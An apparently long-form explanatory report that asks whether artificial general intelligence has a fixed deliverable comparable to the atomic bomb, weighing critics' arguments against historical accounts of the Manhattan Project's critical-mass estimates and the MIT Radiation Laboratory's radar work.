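# Whether artificial general intelligence has a definable deliverable comparable to the atomic bomb

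## The objection and the four questions it raises

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at most or all cognitive tasks. The leading AI companies aim to build it. Scientists and officials have urged governments to pursue it too, with an effort modeled on the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the atomic bomb during the Second World War. In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress recommended such an effort. In a crash program of this kind, a state concentrates money, people and authority on one technical goal under time pressure.

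A crash program seems to need a deliverable, something it must produce to count as finished. For the Manhattan Project, this was a working bomb. Critics of an AGI program say AI has no equivalent because it is a general-purpose technology, which, like electricity, gets its value from many uses across the economy. Engineers improve such a technology in many directions at once, and it has no natural end point. On this view, a Manhattan Project for AGI would be like one for electricity, and nobody could say when either was finished.

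### Settled physics and unsettled minds

*Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, by the historian of science Joseph D. Martin and the philosopher Marta Halina, puts the objection in historical terms. The essay is undated but apparently from 2019, judging by its references. It responds to a series of proposals for AI crash programs. Ron Brachman, for example, who had directed research on cognitive systems at the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, thought that building a system with the competence of a three-year-old would probably take a Manhattan Project. Three of the essay's five differences concern the conditions under which the bomb program worked (the concentration of experts, the money, and the fear of a German bomb), and the other two concern the goal.

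One difference is that physicists had done the hard science before the atomic bomb program began in 1942, so the money went mostly into engineering. Martin and Halina argue that nobody understands the principles that underlie intelligence, in animals or machines, and that a crash program is a much riskier investment when a field's principles are unknown or still changing.

The bomb was also a constrained problem. Once physicists knew that enough of the right kind of atom in a small enough space would explode, they only had to work out how to pack the atoms together. Engineers could list the smaller tasks this involved: separating the rare uranium isotope from the common one, making enough plutonium, and finding a way to detonate it. AGI has no such list and no agreed test. Researchers who study animal minds still argue about what counts as general intelligence and how to detect it, whereas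 everyone on the bomb project knew they had succeeded after the Trinity test, the first nuclear explosion.

The point about settled science has held up less well than the point about the test, because developers can evidently make a lot of progress without a theory of intelligence. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, also argued against an AGI crash program in *AGI is not a milestone*, a May 2025 essay in their newsletter AI Snake Oil. They imagine a far more competent version of o3, then OpenAI's latest model, which searched the web and used software tools as part of its reasoning. They write that building this version would take engineering and more training but no scientific breakthrough, and that it would arguably meet some definitions of AGI.

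People disagree about how far AI has progressed toward AGI. When o3 came out, the economist Tyler Cowen said that if you know AGI when you see it, he had seen it. Others saw a marginal improvement. Cowen has since become warier of the term. In *Human Life in a Post-AGI World*, Cowen (2026) told an audience at Google DeepMind that he was not convinced the concept is well defined, and that he sees a continuum where others see a discrete point.

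Martin and Halina allow one exception. A system that performs a single task usually has a clear criterion of success, often beating the best human. A government could run a crash program for missile guidance or facial recognition and know when it was done. But the comparison with the Manhattan Project would then hold only for that program, not for AI in general.

### An explosion and a product launch

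Narayanan and Kapoor think the bomb was a sensible milestone because it had two properties. It was observable, since an explosion is unmistakable, and it had an immediate impact, first on the war and then on the world order. They think AGI will have neither property, though many people expect it to have both. They support this view by sorting the many definitions of AGI into three kinds.

Some definitions of AGI are based on its impact on the world. In 2018 OpenAI defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Narayanan and Kapoor agree that this would matter enormously, but object that the definition describes a state of the world, which nobody can test for in a laboratory. Whether an AI system can outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets AI systems run large experiments on people. If society refuses, the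 system cannot do the job, however capable it is. Developers also cannot simulate the economy well enough to find out in advance. Under an impact definition, people can therefore tell whether a system is AGI only after a long process of adoption.

Other definitions depend on whether the system understands cause and effect, plans, and picks up new skills as people do. These internal properties are hard to observe, so researchers have used behavior as a stand-in, most famously in the Turing test, and engineers have repeatedly built systems that pass such tests without having the properties. A second problem is that AI systems are jagged, meaning that they beat experts at some tasks and fail at others that people find easy. AI could therefore have large effects long before any system is humanlike throughout, and a definition based on internal properties would miss them.

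That leaves behavior under controlled conditions. In practice, this means scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Anyone can check a score, but developers then build systems to beat the benchmark, and these systems may be of little use outside it.

The three flaws amount to a trade-off, since the definitions that anyone can check in advance are only weakly linked to what people want from AGI. This is why Narayanan and Kapoor call the proliferation of definitions a symptom rather than the disease. People care about AGI for its effects but have to define it by the properties of a system, and the connection between the two depends on how everyone else arranges the world around that system. They conclude that the managers of a crash program could not know when they had reached the goal or how much more they had to spend.

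The two authors are less settled on whether hindsight would help. In May 2025 they held that AGI could be meaningfully judged only in retrospect. By September, in a guide to their position in the same newsletter, by then renamed AI as Normal Technology, they doubted that people would necessarily know even in retrospect.

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) give another reason to expect the disagreement to last. They argue that a shared word creates an "Illusion of Consensus" over goals that differ because people hold different political, social and ethical priorities. More research would not remove that kind of disagreement. A government could give the program a target by writing its own definition, but that would not settle whether the target was worth a crash program.

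### Undefinable, or merely slow to matter?

The objection combines the claim that AGI cannot be defined with a separate claim that reaching it, on any definition, would change little for a long time. The reason given for the second claim is that the effects depend on diffusion, the spread of a technology into actual use together with the changes in work and organization that this requires. Either claim could be true without the other. A government might set a precise threshold, cross it, and see little change for twenty years. It is also possible that a system would have large effects before people agreed on whether to call it AGI.

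Taken literally, the claim about definition is false. Jasmine Sun's *agi (disambiguation)* (2025) traces half a century of definitions, several of them quite precise. Critics of the normal-technology view have a better reply, that a concept can be vague at its edges and still be useful. The AI Futures Project is the research group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon far surpasses people. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) borrows a joke from an earlier paper that "proved" no machine could be larger than a human because size has many dimensions. The question of whether a very long, very thin snake is bigger than a man may have no answer, but a jumbo jet certainly is. In the same way, nobody can say whether Mozart was cleverer than Einstein, but he was clearly cleverer than a tree shrew. oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026),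 similarly argues that intelligence can have many dimensions and still allow a ranking.

Both replies rebut the charge that talk of superhuman AI is meaningless, but they are less useful to a program manager. A ranking shows which of two systems is ahead, but a program also needs a point on the ranking at which the work is finished. The jumbo-jet reply supplies one only if the program aims so far beyond human ability that no reasonable person could dispute the result, which is much more than most definitions of AGI require.

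The two camps have written a definition together. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) describes "strong AGI" as something like "humans in the cloud", meaning systems that learn, adapt, work autonomously and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and that can do virtually everything people do, faster and more cheaply. The critics can therefore specify a target, but they disagree with their co-authors about where anyone could build it. Narayanan and Kapoor regard AGI in any sense as a joint property of a system and its environment, and they expect strong AGI to need a long feedback loop with the real world. If they are right, no laboratory could finish it and hand it over, however clear the definition.

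Narayanan bases the claim about diffusion on the history of factory electrification in a July 2026 keynote, published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). Factory owners first tried replacing steam boilers with electric generators, which did not work. It took 40 years to develop an approach that did. Because electric power could go wherever it was needed, owners could rearrange the whole factory around the assembly line, which in turn meant new ways of training and hiring workers and new labor laws. Narayanan divides AI's route to economic effect into better models, products that use them, early adoption, and structural adaptation. He argues that the last stage takes decades and has not really started even in software engineering, where people adopted AI early.

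The same argument applies to rivalry between states. dkalish's *Existential and/or Normal Technology* points out that Narayanan and Kapoor follow the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who argues in his 2024 book that the spread of a technology through an economy decides economic competition. Narayanan and Kapoor add that AI capabilities pass quickly from one country to another, so the winner of a race to AGI would gain a lead of months in a contest that lasts decades.

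The AI Futures Project replies that its opponents focus on cautious institutions such as hospitals and courts, when the boldest users set the pace of adoption and many of them never ask their institutions for permission. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor answer with an American Medical Association survey in which about 12% of doctors reported asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The large gap between the two figures leaves the speed of diffusion in dispute.

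For a crash program, the more important point is that the AI Futures Project rests its case on adoption by the AI companies themselves, the government and the military. A state that paid for AGI to break codes or plan operations would not have to wait for hospitals to reorganize. Narayanan and Kapoor say in a footnote to their 2025 essay that they do not analyze military AI there. Their diffusion argument is therefore strong against a program that promises economic growth but largely untested against one that promises military advantage, as the Manhattan Project did. AI may also become dangerous before it spreads through the wider economy. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, considers a critic who accepts their economic picture so far but still fears that AI will quickly become dangerous in fields such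 as cyberattack and biology.

oliviahelens objects on different grounds. Slow adoption is a fact about institutions, she writes, and reveals little about the technology they are adopting; electricity is a poor comparison because earlier inventions assisted thought and AI imitates it. Yet she also thinks Narayanan and Kapoor closer to right than wrong about the labor market of 2035. For a program that must justify itself within a few years, slow institutions are a serious obstacle whatever they reveal about AI.

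Narayanan and Kapoor limit their diffusion claim in the joint text, where they agree that if strong AGI were developed and deployed within the next decade, the world would not be normal at all. The claim that AGI would change little for a long time thus holds for the weaker definitions, which a company might plausibly announce it had met.

### Four questions for any proposed target

These arguments lead to four questions to ask about any proposed target for an AI program. This report assembled the set, and no author lists the four together.

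1. Can the target be specified before it is built?
2. Can outsiders tell when it is reached?
3. Does reaching it achieve the program's purpose?
4. Does it stay fixed while the work goes on?

The question about specification comes from Martin and Halina's contrast between the bomb and AGI. A description in words is a start, but their example sets a higher standard, because the bomb's builders could also work out from the goal which problems they had to solve.

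Outsiders, including any government that funds a program, need a better check than the builders' word because the builders have their own reasons to announce success. Narayanan and Kapoor note that AI companies have promised AGI within a few years, and that declaring it may help their valuations, market share and recruitment. Sun expects some company to declare AGI, perhaps after doing well on a batch of benchmarks, and expects people to argue about it online while the rest of the world looks much as it did the day before.

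The question about purpose can't be answered until someone says what the program is for, because the same system might meet an intelligence agency's needs but not a finance ministry's.

Definitions that compare AI with people are inherently prone to drift, so the target may not stay fixed. Once machines do a task cheaply, Narayanan and Kapoor observe, its value falls and people move to other work, so "most economically valuable work" comes to mean different work. Opinion can also move the standard up or down. oliviahelens recalls that when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, skeptics decided that chess had only ever needed brute force, and moved the test of real intelligence to Go or to language. Sun finds that the industry's own definitions have instead slipped over the decades toward what is measurable and achievable. Whether a program meets its target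 could therefore depend on how the standard has changed.

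## The atomic bomb as a deliverable

Before anyone had built any part of a bomb, physicists could state the goal of the Manhattan Project as a certain mass of uranium-235. Their first estimate was badly wrong, but measurement could correct it.

### Why a bomb has a minimum size

In December 1938, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann bombarded uranium with neutrons, the uncharged particles in atomic nuclei, and unexpectedly found barium, a much lighter element. The physicists Lise Meitner and Otto Robert Frisch concluded that the uranium nucleus had split in two and named the process fission. The historian Richard Rhodes writes in his introduction to Serber's *The Los Alamos Primer* (1992) that burning hydrogen releases about 5 electron volts (a very small unit of energy) per atom, whereas splitting a uranium atom releases about 170 million.

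Fission also releases neutrons, slightly more than two on average, and these can split other nuclei in a chain reaction. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons from one fission that cause another. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out. If k is 2, the number of fissions doubles at every step, and about 80 doublings, which take less than a millionth of a second, are enough to split every nucleus in a kilogram of uranium.

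Almost all natural uranium is the isotope (variant) uranium-238, in which k is too low for an explosion. The physicist Robert Serber estimated k for this isotope in 1943, starting from 2.2 neutrons per fission. About three-quarters of these have enough energy to split another uranium-238 nucleus, and only about a quarter of those do so before collisions slow them down, so k is roughly 2.2 × 3/4 × 1/4, or 0.4. Neutrons of any energy can split uranium-235, but it makes up only 0.7% of natural uranium. Serber thought the builders would have to raise this share at least tenfold.

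Even pure uranium-235 will not explode in small pieces, because too many neutrons escape through the surface before they hit anything. A larger sphere has less surface for its volume, so a smaller share of neutrons escapes and each fission causes more new ones. At the critical mass, each fission causes exactly one more on average. The bomb was unusually easy to specify because a piece of uranium is safe to carry around below this mass and explodes above it. Some writers have since used this sharp threshold as a model for AI progress.

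### From one pound to 100 kilograms

Rudolf Peierls, a physicist who had left Nazi Germany for Britain, published a theory of critical mass in the autumn of 1939. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, he put no numbers into his formulas because physicists knew the relevant quantities only roughly. A few months later Frisch, by then also in Birmingham, asked him what would happen in a large sample of pure uranium-235.

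Frisch and Peierls gave the British government their answer in March 1940, in the *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum*. They assumed that a neutron would travel 2.6 centimeters on average before it split a nucleus, and calculated a critical radius of 0.8 times that distance, or 2.1 centimeters. A sphere of that size weighs about 600 grams, and they suggested about a kilogram for a bomb.

The correct figure for a bare sphere is 52 kilograms, as the physicist Reed (2017) notes in *Revisiting The Los Alamos Primer*, so the first estimate was too low by a factor of almost ninety. Most of the error came from the fission cross-section, the effective area that a nucleus presents to a passing neutron. According to *Frisch's likely path to the 2.1 cm critical radius* (2026), Frisch and Peierls assumed a value twenty times the one known in 1940 and ignored the large scattering cross-section, which was also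 known. *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024) nevertheless judges their analysis fundamentally sound. The two assessments are compatible because Frisch and Peierls understood that the bomb's size depended on a balance between the neutrons that fission produces and those that escape, even though they used the wrong fission cross-section to calculate it.

In a companion paper for readers without physics, Frisch and Peierls described the critical size as the only uncertainty in their conclusions, and wrote that experimenters could settle it as soon as they had separated a small amount of uranium-235.

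The British government set up a group of scientists, the MAUD Committee, to examine the idea. By July 1941 they had something close to a specification (MAUD Committee, 1941). A bomb would contain about 25 pounds (11 kilograms) of uranium-235 and do as much damage as 1,800 tons of TNT. A plant to make enough for three bombs a month would cost about £5 million, and the material for the first bomb could be ready by the end of 1943. The committee warned that nobody could test the main principle on a small scale, since a piece below the critical mass does not explode. It recommended going ahead because it thought any error in its estimate of the critical size was unlikely to be large enough to matter.

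The Americans had not yet settled on a bomb. The earlier *Report of the Uranium Committee*, from a committee led by the physicist Arthur Compton, lists several military uses of fission, beginning with scattering radioactive material over an enemy. The British MAUD Committee observed that most American work concerned power rather than weapons. Vannevar Bush, who directed American war research, received a draft of the British report in July 1941, according to the US Department of Energy's *The MAUD Report*.

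That November, Compton's committee at the National Academy of Sciences (1941) reported on the bomb alone. It called the prospect of an immensely destructive weapon "as sure as any untried prediction based upon theory and experiment can be". It estimated that a bomb would need between 2 and 100 kilograms of uranium-235, but did not think the exact amount very important, since a bigger bomb would also be more destructive. The goal was definite enough to act on well before anyone knew the required mass precisely.

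### Serber's estimate, step by step

The US Army took charge of the project in 1942, and in spring 1943 scientists began arriving at a new laboratory in Los Alamos, New Mexico, to design the weapon. Serber gave them five introductory lectures, which about 50 people attended, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. The physicist Edward Condon took notes, which became the Los Alamos Primer that the laboratory gave to later recruits.

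Serber opened his lectures by stating the project's goal, which was "to produce a practical military weapon in the form of a bomb" that would get its energy from a "fast neutron chain reaction" in one or more of the materials known to undergo fission. Reed takes "practical" to mean that the weapon had to survive a long combat flight in a bomber. The rest of the lectures, as Serber and Condon recorded them, dealt with the problems that followed from this goal. One of the first was how much uranium-235 the bomb needed.

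Serber began with simple diffusion theory, which treats neutrons as if they were a gas spreading from where they are dense to where they are sparse. The number of neutrons in any small region changes because some drift in or out and because fission makes new ones:

$$\frac{\partial N}{\partial t} = D\,\nabla^2 N + \frac{\nu - 1}{\tau}\,N$$

Here N is the density of neutrons, D measures how readily they spread, ν is the number released per fission, and τ is the average time before a neutron causes a fission. The equation has ν − 1 because each fission uses up one neutron. To solve it for a sphere, Serber assumed that the density falls to zero at the surface. The critical radius is the one at which the gains and losses cancel:

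$$R_c = \pi\sqrt{\frac{\lambda_f\,\lambda_t}{3(\nu-1)}}$$

In this formula λ<sub>f</sub> is the average distance a neutron travels before causing a fission, about 13 centimeters, and λ<sub>t</sub> is a distance that reflects how often collisions deflect the neutron, about 5 centimeters. With ν at 2.2, these rounded figures give a radius of a little over 13 centimeters. Serber's result was 13.5 centimeters, and a uranium sphere of that radius weighs about 200 kilograms.

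Serber knew that this estimate was too high, because it rests on the false assumption that the density of neutrons is zero at the surface. That assumption makes the density fall too steeply toward the edge, and since neutrons diffuse faster down a steeper slope, the theory overestimates how many escape. A better treatment cuts the radius by about a third, to 9 centimeters. Mass depends on the cube of the radius, so the estimate drops to about 60 kilograms. Serber gave this correction in the lectures without explaining it. In his notes to the 1992 edition, he regretted asking his listeners to take so much on faith, and recalled keeping things short because the experimenters were in a hurry to set up their equipment.

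The last step was to surround the uranium-235 with a tamper, a heavy shell that reflects some of the escaping neutrons back. In simple diffusion theory, a very thick shell that absorbs no neutrons halves the critical radius and cuts the critical mass to an eighth. In the more exact theory, the mass falls only to a quarter. For a shell of ordinary uranium, the best calculations in 1943 gave a critical radius of 6 centimeters and a critical mass of 15 kilograms. The shell would weigh about a ton.

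| Estimate | Uranium-235 | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Frisch and Peierls, 1940 | 0.6 kg | Bare critical sphere |
| MAUD Committee, 1941 | about 11 kg | Material in one bomb |
| National Academy of Sciences, 1941 | 2 to 100 kg | Mass needed for an explosion |
| Serber and Condon, 1943: simple diffusion | 200 kg | Bare critical sphere |
| The same, with a better boundary | 60 kg | Bare critical sphere |
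| The same, with a uranium tamper | 15 kg | Critical sphere inside a heavy shell |
| Modern value, from Reed | 52 kg | Bare critical sphere |

Serber's estimate of 60 kilograms for the critical mass was close to the modern value of 52, partly by luck. He later wondered whether his mistakes had canceled out, and they nearly had, because his fission cross-section was too large and his number of neutrons per fission was too small.

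The lecture notes warned that only an actual test could settle the critical masses. Los Alamos did not have enough material for such a test until early 1945. The experimenters then made spheres of increasing size, put a neutron source at the center of each, and measured how many neutrons came out. Neutron multiplication rose with the size of the sphere, so they could extrapolate to the radius at which it would become infinite. This let them measure how close a sphere was to critical mass without reaching it.

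### What the target bought

The calculations also let the rest of the project start before the material existed. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official account by the physicist Henry Smyth that the US government published in 1945, explains that theorists used data from tiny samples to estimate the dimensions of the gun that would fire pieces of uranium together, guide the choice of tamper, and work out how impurities would affect the explosion.

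Most of the money went on making the fissile material. The nuclear weapons historian Alex Wellerstein writes in *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* (2013) that the two sites that produced it, Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Hanford in Washington State, accounted for around 80% of total spending. Los Alamos accounted for 4%.

The project's managers knew what they had to produce but not which method would work, so they paid for several. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* lists $512 million for a plant at Oak Ridge that separated uranium-235 by passing gas through porous barriers, and $478 million for another that used magnets. Hanford cost another $390 million. Its reactors turned uranium-238 into plutonium, an artificial element that can also sustain an explosive chain reaction. The managers could compare these methods because each plant produced bomb material that they could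 weigh and check for purity.

In Scientific American's *Why we need to stop comparing every Big Science project to the Manhattan Project*, the chemist Ashutosh Jogalekar agrees with Martin and Halina that the bomb was mostly an engineering project with a well-understood goal. He thinks the right comparison for a project to map the human brain is the small-scale nuclear physics of the 1930s, when researchers were still finding out how nuclei behave.

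The bomb's cost was hard to predict even though the goal was well understood. In November 1941 the National Academy committee expected a separation plant to cost at most about $100 million, but Oak Ridge eventually cost almost twelve times that. Bush told President Roosevelt in December 1942 that the whole effort would need $400 million, and the final bill was about $2 billion. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that the managers of an AGI program could not know how much more they had to spend, but the same complaint would have applied to the bomb, at least for most of the war.

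In *Do We Want Another Manhattan Project?* (2012), Wellerstein calls the bomb a huge gamble with long odds, which people forget because it succeeded. This is compatible with Jogalekar's account, because people can know exactly what they are trying to make and still have a poor chance of making it in time. By late 1941 the scientists had little doubt that a bomb was physically possible. The gamble was that industry could produce enough material before the war ended.

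### Trinity and the size of the explosion

At 5:30 in the morning on July 16, 1945, the project exploded a plutonium device in the New Mexico desert. The Trinity test released as much energy as 18,600 tons of TNT. Any outsider allowed to look could have told that the bomb worked. But Bush had deliberately kept the project from Congress at large, and officials turned away members who tried to investigate it, including Harry Truman, then a senator. The public found out when the United States bombed Hiroshima three weeks later.

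The Hiroshima bomb was a different design, a gun-type weapon that used uranium-235. In a planning memorandum, *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*, General Groves, who ran the project, wrote that he did not think a full-scale test was necessary. The laboratory trusted the gun design enough to let it be used on a city untested.

The threshold between no explosion and an explosion was sharp, but the yield, the total energy released, could vary widely. A chain reaction heats the uranium so violently that it expands, which lets more neutrons escape and stops the reaction before most of the uranium has undergone fission. In a bomb with two critical masses of uranium-235, an expansion of about a centimeter is enough to stop it. Small differences in timing therefore make a big difference to the yield, and the theorists disagreed about how large it would be. The National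 Academy committee noted that the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer's estimates of the fraction that would undergo fission were about ten times higher than other people's. Serber calculated less than 1% for a bomb without a tamper. The Hiroshima bomb, which had a tamper, achieved about 2%.

Serber named no minimum yield, as Reed points out, even in his statement of the project's object. The builders could leave the yield open because every plausible value was large enough to satisfy the funders. In 1941 the MAUD Committee had predicted that its uranium bomb would yield the equivalent of 1,800 tons of TNT, about a tenth of the Trinity yield, and even that was far beyond any ordinary bomb.

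### Where the comparison becomes untidy

The program nearly failed after most of the physics was supposed to be over. Los Alamos had planned to use a gun for plutonium too, firing one piece into another at up to 3,000 feet per second. In the summer of 1944, the first reactor-made plutonium arrived, and the physicist Emilio Segrè found that its nuclei split on their own far too often. Reactors also produce plutonium-240, a contaminant that constantly emits neutrons. Reed calculates that if it made up 1% of the 6 kilograms of plutonium in a bomb, about seven stray neutrons would appear during the 100 millionths of a second that a gun needs to join the pieces. One of them would almost certainly start the reaction too early, and the plutonium would blow itself apart with little effect.

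The laboratory abandoned the plutonium gun and turned to implosion, which uses precisely shaped explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium until it becomes critical. Rhodes quotes the laboratory's technical history, which described implosion as the only real hope at that point, and not a very good one. The episode weakens the claim that the hard science was complete before the program began. Still, the physicists knew exactly what had gone wrong and that a replacement had to assemble the plutonium within a few millionths of a second. The bomb is therefore a good example of a target that can be specified in advance, because the goal and most of the subproblems were clear early, even though one of the solutions was not.

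The crisis also showed that the military deliverable was a supply of bombs rather than a single device. Rhodes writes that without plutonium the project would have had only one bomb by the summer of 1945, and that no one believed one bomb could make a decisive difference to the war. The MAUD Committee had already thought in terms of three bombs a month, and Groves's schedule called for further uranium bombs about sixty days apart. Trinity established that a bomb could work, but the army wanted continued production.

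It is harder to say whether the bomb achieved the program's purpose, because the purpose changed. Frisch and Peierls had wanted a bomb as a counter-threat in case Germany built one first. They warned that it would probably kill large numbers of civilians, which might make it unsuitable for Britain to use. The German program lost priority in 1942, before the American plants were running, and Wellerstein notes that Germany never committed the resources for a real attempt to build a bomb. By the time of the Trinity test, Germany had surrendered. American planners had already changed their aim from deterring a German bomb to using their own, and their target from Germany to Japan.

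The program continued anyway. Wellerstein thinks it had become institutionally impossible to stop, because so much money and effort had gone into it that the highest planners could hardly suggest stopping, and secrecy kept out anyone else who might have. This is his main objection to the weekly calls for a new Manhattan Project for causes such as cancer or solar power. People who make them imagine experts, plentiful money and results within a few years, and leave out the secrecy, the weak oversight and the changes of aim. He would consider repeating it only for a threat comparable to the feared Nazi atomic bomb.

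Japan surrendered within weeks of Trinity, but historians still dispute how much the bombs contributed. Wellerstein sees good reasons to think the war would have ended fairly soon without them, and thinks the main question is on what terms and with what losses. The bomb came too late for the purpose that had justified starting the project, and it is still unclear how much it served the later purpose of ending the war with Japan.

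The bomb was also only partly a fixed target. The critical mass of uranium-235 did not change between 1940 and 1945, though estimates of it did. The government's aims, however, kept changing after the war. Production declined at first, but by the end of the 1940s the United States was expanding it again, and the production system eventually became several times larger than anyone would have guessed during the original project. In 1950, President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb, which gets much of its energy from fusing light nuclei. Its first full-scale test, in 1952, was roughly 500 times as powerful as Trinity. Physicists could calculate the least material needed for a bomb, but not how many bombs the government should build or how powerful they should be.

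## Wartime radar and Japan's Fifth Generation computers

The objection to an AGI program assumes that a crash program needs a single fixed end product, as the Manhattan Project had. Two other programs suggest that such a product is neither necessary nor sufficient for success. During World War II, the Radiation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) was very successful in developing radar, although nobody could have said what finished radar would look like. Japan's Fifth Generation Computer Systems project, which began in 1982 and lasted ten years, reached its numerical performance target but failed commercially.

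### Three projects, then a hundred

Radar locates an object by sending out short pulses of radio waves and timing the echoes. The width of the beam is roughly proportional to the wavelength divided by the width of the antenna. Cutting the wavelength from 150 centimeters to 10 therefore lets an antenna one-fifteenth as wide produce an equally narrow beam, and an antenna that small fits in the nose of an aircraft. Engineers in Britain, Germany and the United States understood this before the war, but none could generate enough power at such short wavelengths. The best American tube produced about one watt at 10 centimeters.

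In February 1940 the British physicists John Randall and Harry Boot invented the cavity magnetron, a vacuum tube that generated thousands of watts. A British mission showed one to American scientists that September, and tests at Bell Telephone Laboratories measured about 15 kilowatts. The National Defense Research Committee, which organized American civilian science for the war, then set up the Radiation Laboratory to build radar around the magnetron.

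About 15 physicists came to the Radiation Laboratory's first meeting in November 1940. Its director, Lee DuBridge, wrote in Henney's *Index* (1953) that the staff numbered just under 4,000 by the end of the war. MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which later took on many of those staff, puts the peak at 3,500 and spending in 1945 at close to $4 million a month. The Radiation Laboratory's research contracts totaled about $100 million, roughly a twentieth of the cost of the atomic bomb.

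DuBridge counted about 100 models of radar that the laboratory had fully or partly completed. By the end of the war, manufacturers had produced more than $1.5 billion worth of equipment that originated there and had orders for another $1 billion. MIT News credits the laboratory with almost half of the radar deployed in the war, though the usual figure, 48%, is a share of only American spending. In *History and Activities of the Radiation Laboratory* (DuBridge, 1946), the director shared the credit with British laboratories, the American armed services and industry.

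The laboratory started with only three projects: a radar for night fighters, a radar to aim anti-aircraft guns, and a long-range navigation system. The night-fighter radar came first. A crude version worked on an MIT roof in January 1941 and flew in a bomber that March. On one of the March flights it picked up surfaced submarines three miles away, although nobody had made detecting submarines a priority. By July the British wanted the laboratory to concentrate on submarines, and DuBridge began to phase out the night-fighter project. He later judged it less important to the war than the many projects that grew out of it.

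| System | What the armed forces needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SCR-584 gun-laying radar | Anti-aircraft guns that follow a target automatically | Nearly 1,700 sets built |
| Loran navigation | Position fixes for ships and aircraft far from land | 70 stations, covering about 30% of the Earth's surface |
| H2X bombing radar | Bombing through cloud | Widely used from late 1943, but with a typical error of about two miles |
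| Cadillac airborne radar | Warning of low-flying aircraft beyond a ship's horizon | About twice the range of the best shipboard sets, but too late for the war |

Each system had its own point of completion. In February 1942 the army's Coast Artillery Board tested the prototype of the SCR-584 at Fort Monroe in Virginia. Over sixty tracking runs, its probable error was less than a tenth of a degree in angle and about 20 yards in distance. The board judged it better than any comparable equipment it had tested, and in April the army ordered 1,256 units. The army could check for itself that the radar worked, as it later could with the atomic bomb.

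### Staying ahead of countermeasures

Radar as a whole had no such test, partly because the enemy kept reacting. German submarines carried receivers that picked up the long waves of older airborne radars, so their crews could dive before an aircraft arrived. Those receivers could not pick up the 10-centimeter waves of the new radar. According to Lincoln Laboratory, submarines sank 117 Allied ships in November 1942, but only 9 in September and October 1943 together, when aircraft with the new radar destroyed 25 submarines. Lincoln Laboratory credits radar with this reversal, although new searchlights and anti-submarine mortars also helped.

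A radar that was good enough one year might therefore fail the next. The Allies also worked on detecting and jamming enemy radar, at a separate laboratory of about 800 people at Harvard University.

The Radiation Laboratory had a 3-centimeter magnetron running by the spring of 1941, while its first 10-centimeter sets were still experimental. The H2X bombing radar used the shorter wavelength, which gave a sharper picture of the ground and which German receivers again could not detect. Equipment that worked at 1 centimeter was just going into production when the war ended. DuBridge wrote in Henney's volume that the early sets were crude and inefficient compared with the later apparatus.

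The laboratory closed on December 31, 1945, because the war was over, not because radar was complete. Its managers had not known how long the work would last. Until the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, DuBridge half expected the laboratory to fold within a year. In the spring of 1941 Congress had not yet voted money for the following year, so MIT guaranteed half a million dollars in salaries and John D. Rockefeller Jr. another half million. Uncertainty about the final cost mattered less than it did for the bomb, because the laboratory was delivering useful equipment long before it closed.

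### Who set the requirements

The atomic bomb program had one end product, so its builders could work backward from a critical mass. The radar program met a series of military needs, often using better components for later ones than it had for the first. A program of this kind can succeed while the technology is still advancing if its user keeps specifying what is needed next.

DuBridge, however, wrote that although the armed forces sometimes stated their needs precisely, the laboratory did not wait for official requests. Its scientists studied the progress of the war, tried to anticipate what the forces would need, and often had to do "strenuous 'selling'" to convince them. According to Hackaday's *Remembering the MIT Radiation Laboratory* (2022), the physicist Isidor Rabi, who led the research division, tested new ideas by asking about their use in the war.

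Karl Compton, the president of MIT and brother of Arthur Compton, explains in the same volume as DuBridge how one committee of scientists and officers worked out requirements. The members imagined an American force crossing the Atlantic, landing in North Africa, and fighting its way through Italy into Germany. At every stage they asked whether radar would help, and whether it would help more than any other method. If it would, they asked whether a suitable set existed, and if not, what its specifications and priority should be. (Compton dates the exercise to early 1943 and says the committee knew of no such plan, but the real landings had taken place the previous November, so he may have misremembered the year.)

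So the laboratory could sometimes succeed without the armed forces writing the requirements, but only if they wanted the result. Some of its work failed because they didn't want it or because their needs had changed. In 1944 the Army Air Forces sent one of the laboratory's few long-range warning radars to the Pacific island of Saipan. Commanders there showed little interest, and the set sat in crates for months. On November 27, Japanese aircraft flew in below the existing radar's coverage. That raid and the ones that followed destroyed eleven B-29 bombers and killed 45 Americans.

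The laboratory's systems for aiming aircraft guns automatically also saw no significant combat use. In its postwar review, the laboratory blamed overambitious designs, responsibility divided between radar and gunsight developers, and changes in tactics that reduced demand before lighter systems were ready. Working closely with users didn't prevent failures like this, though it made them easier to notice.

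One successful laboratory is weak evidence for a general rule, and this one had advantages that an AGI program would lack. The magnetron had solved the hardest problem before the laboratory opened, and physicists already understood radio waves, though they still had things to learn about microwave components. The war also gave quick feedback, since a navy could see within months whether it was losing fewer ships. The people running a peacetime program for economic growth would wait much longer to find out whether its systems helped, especially if Narayanan is right that organizations take decades to adapt.

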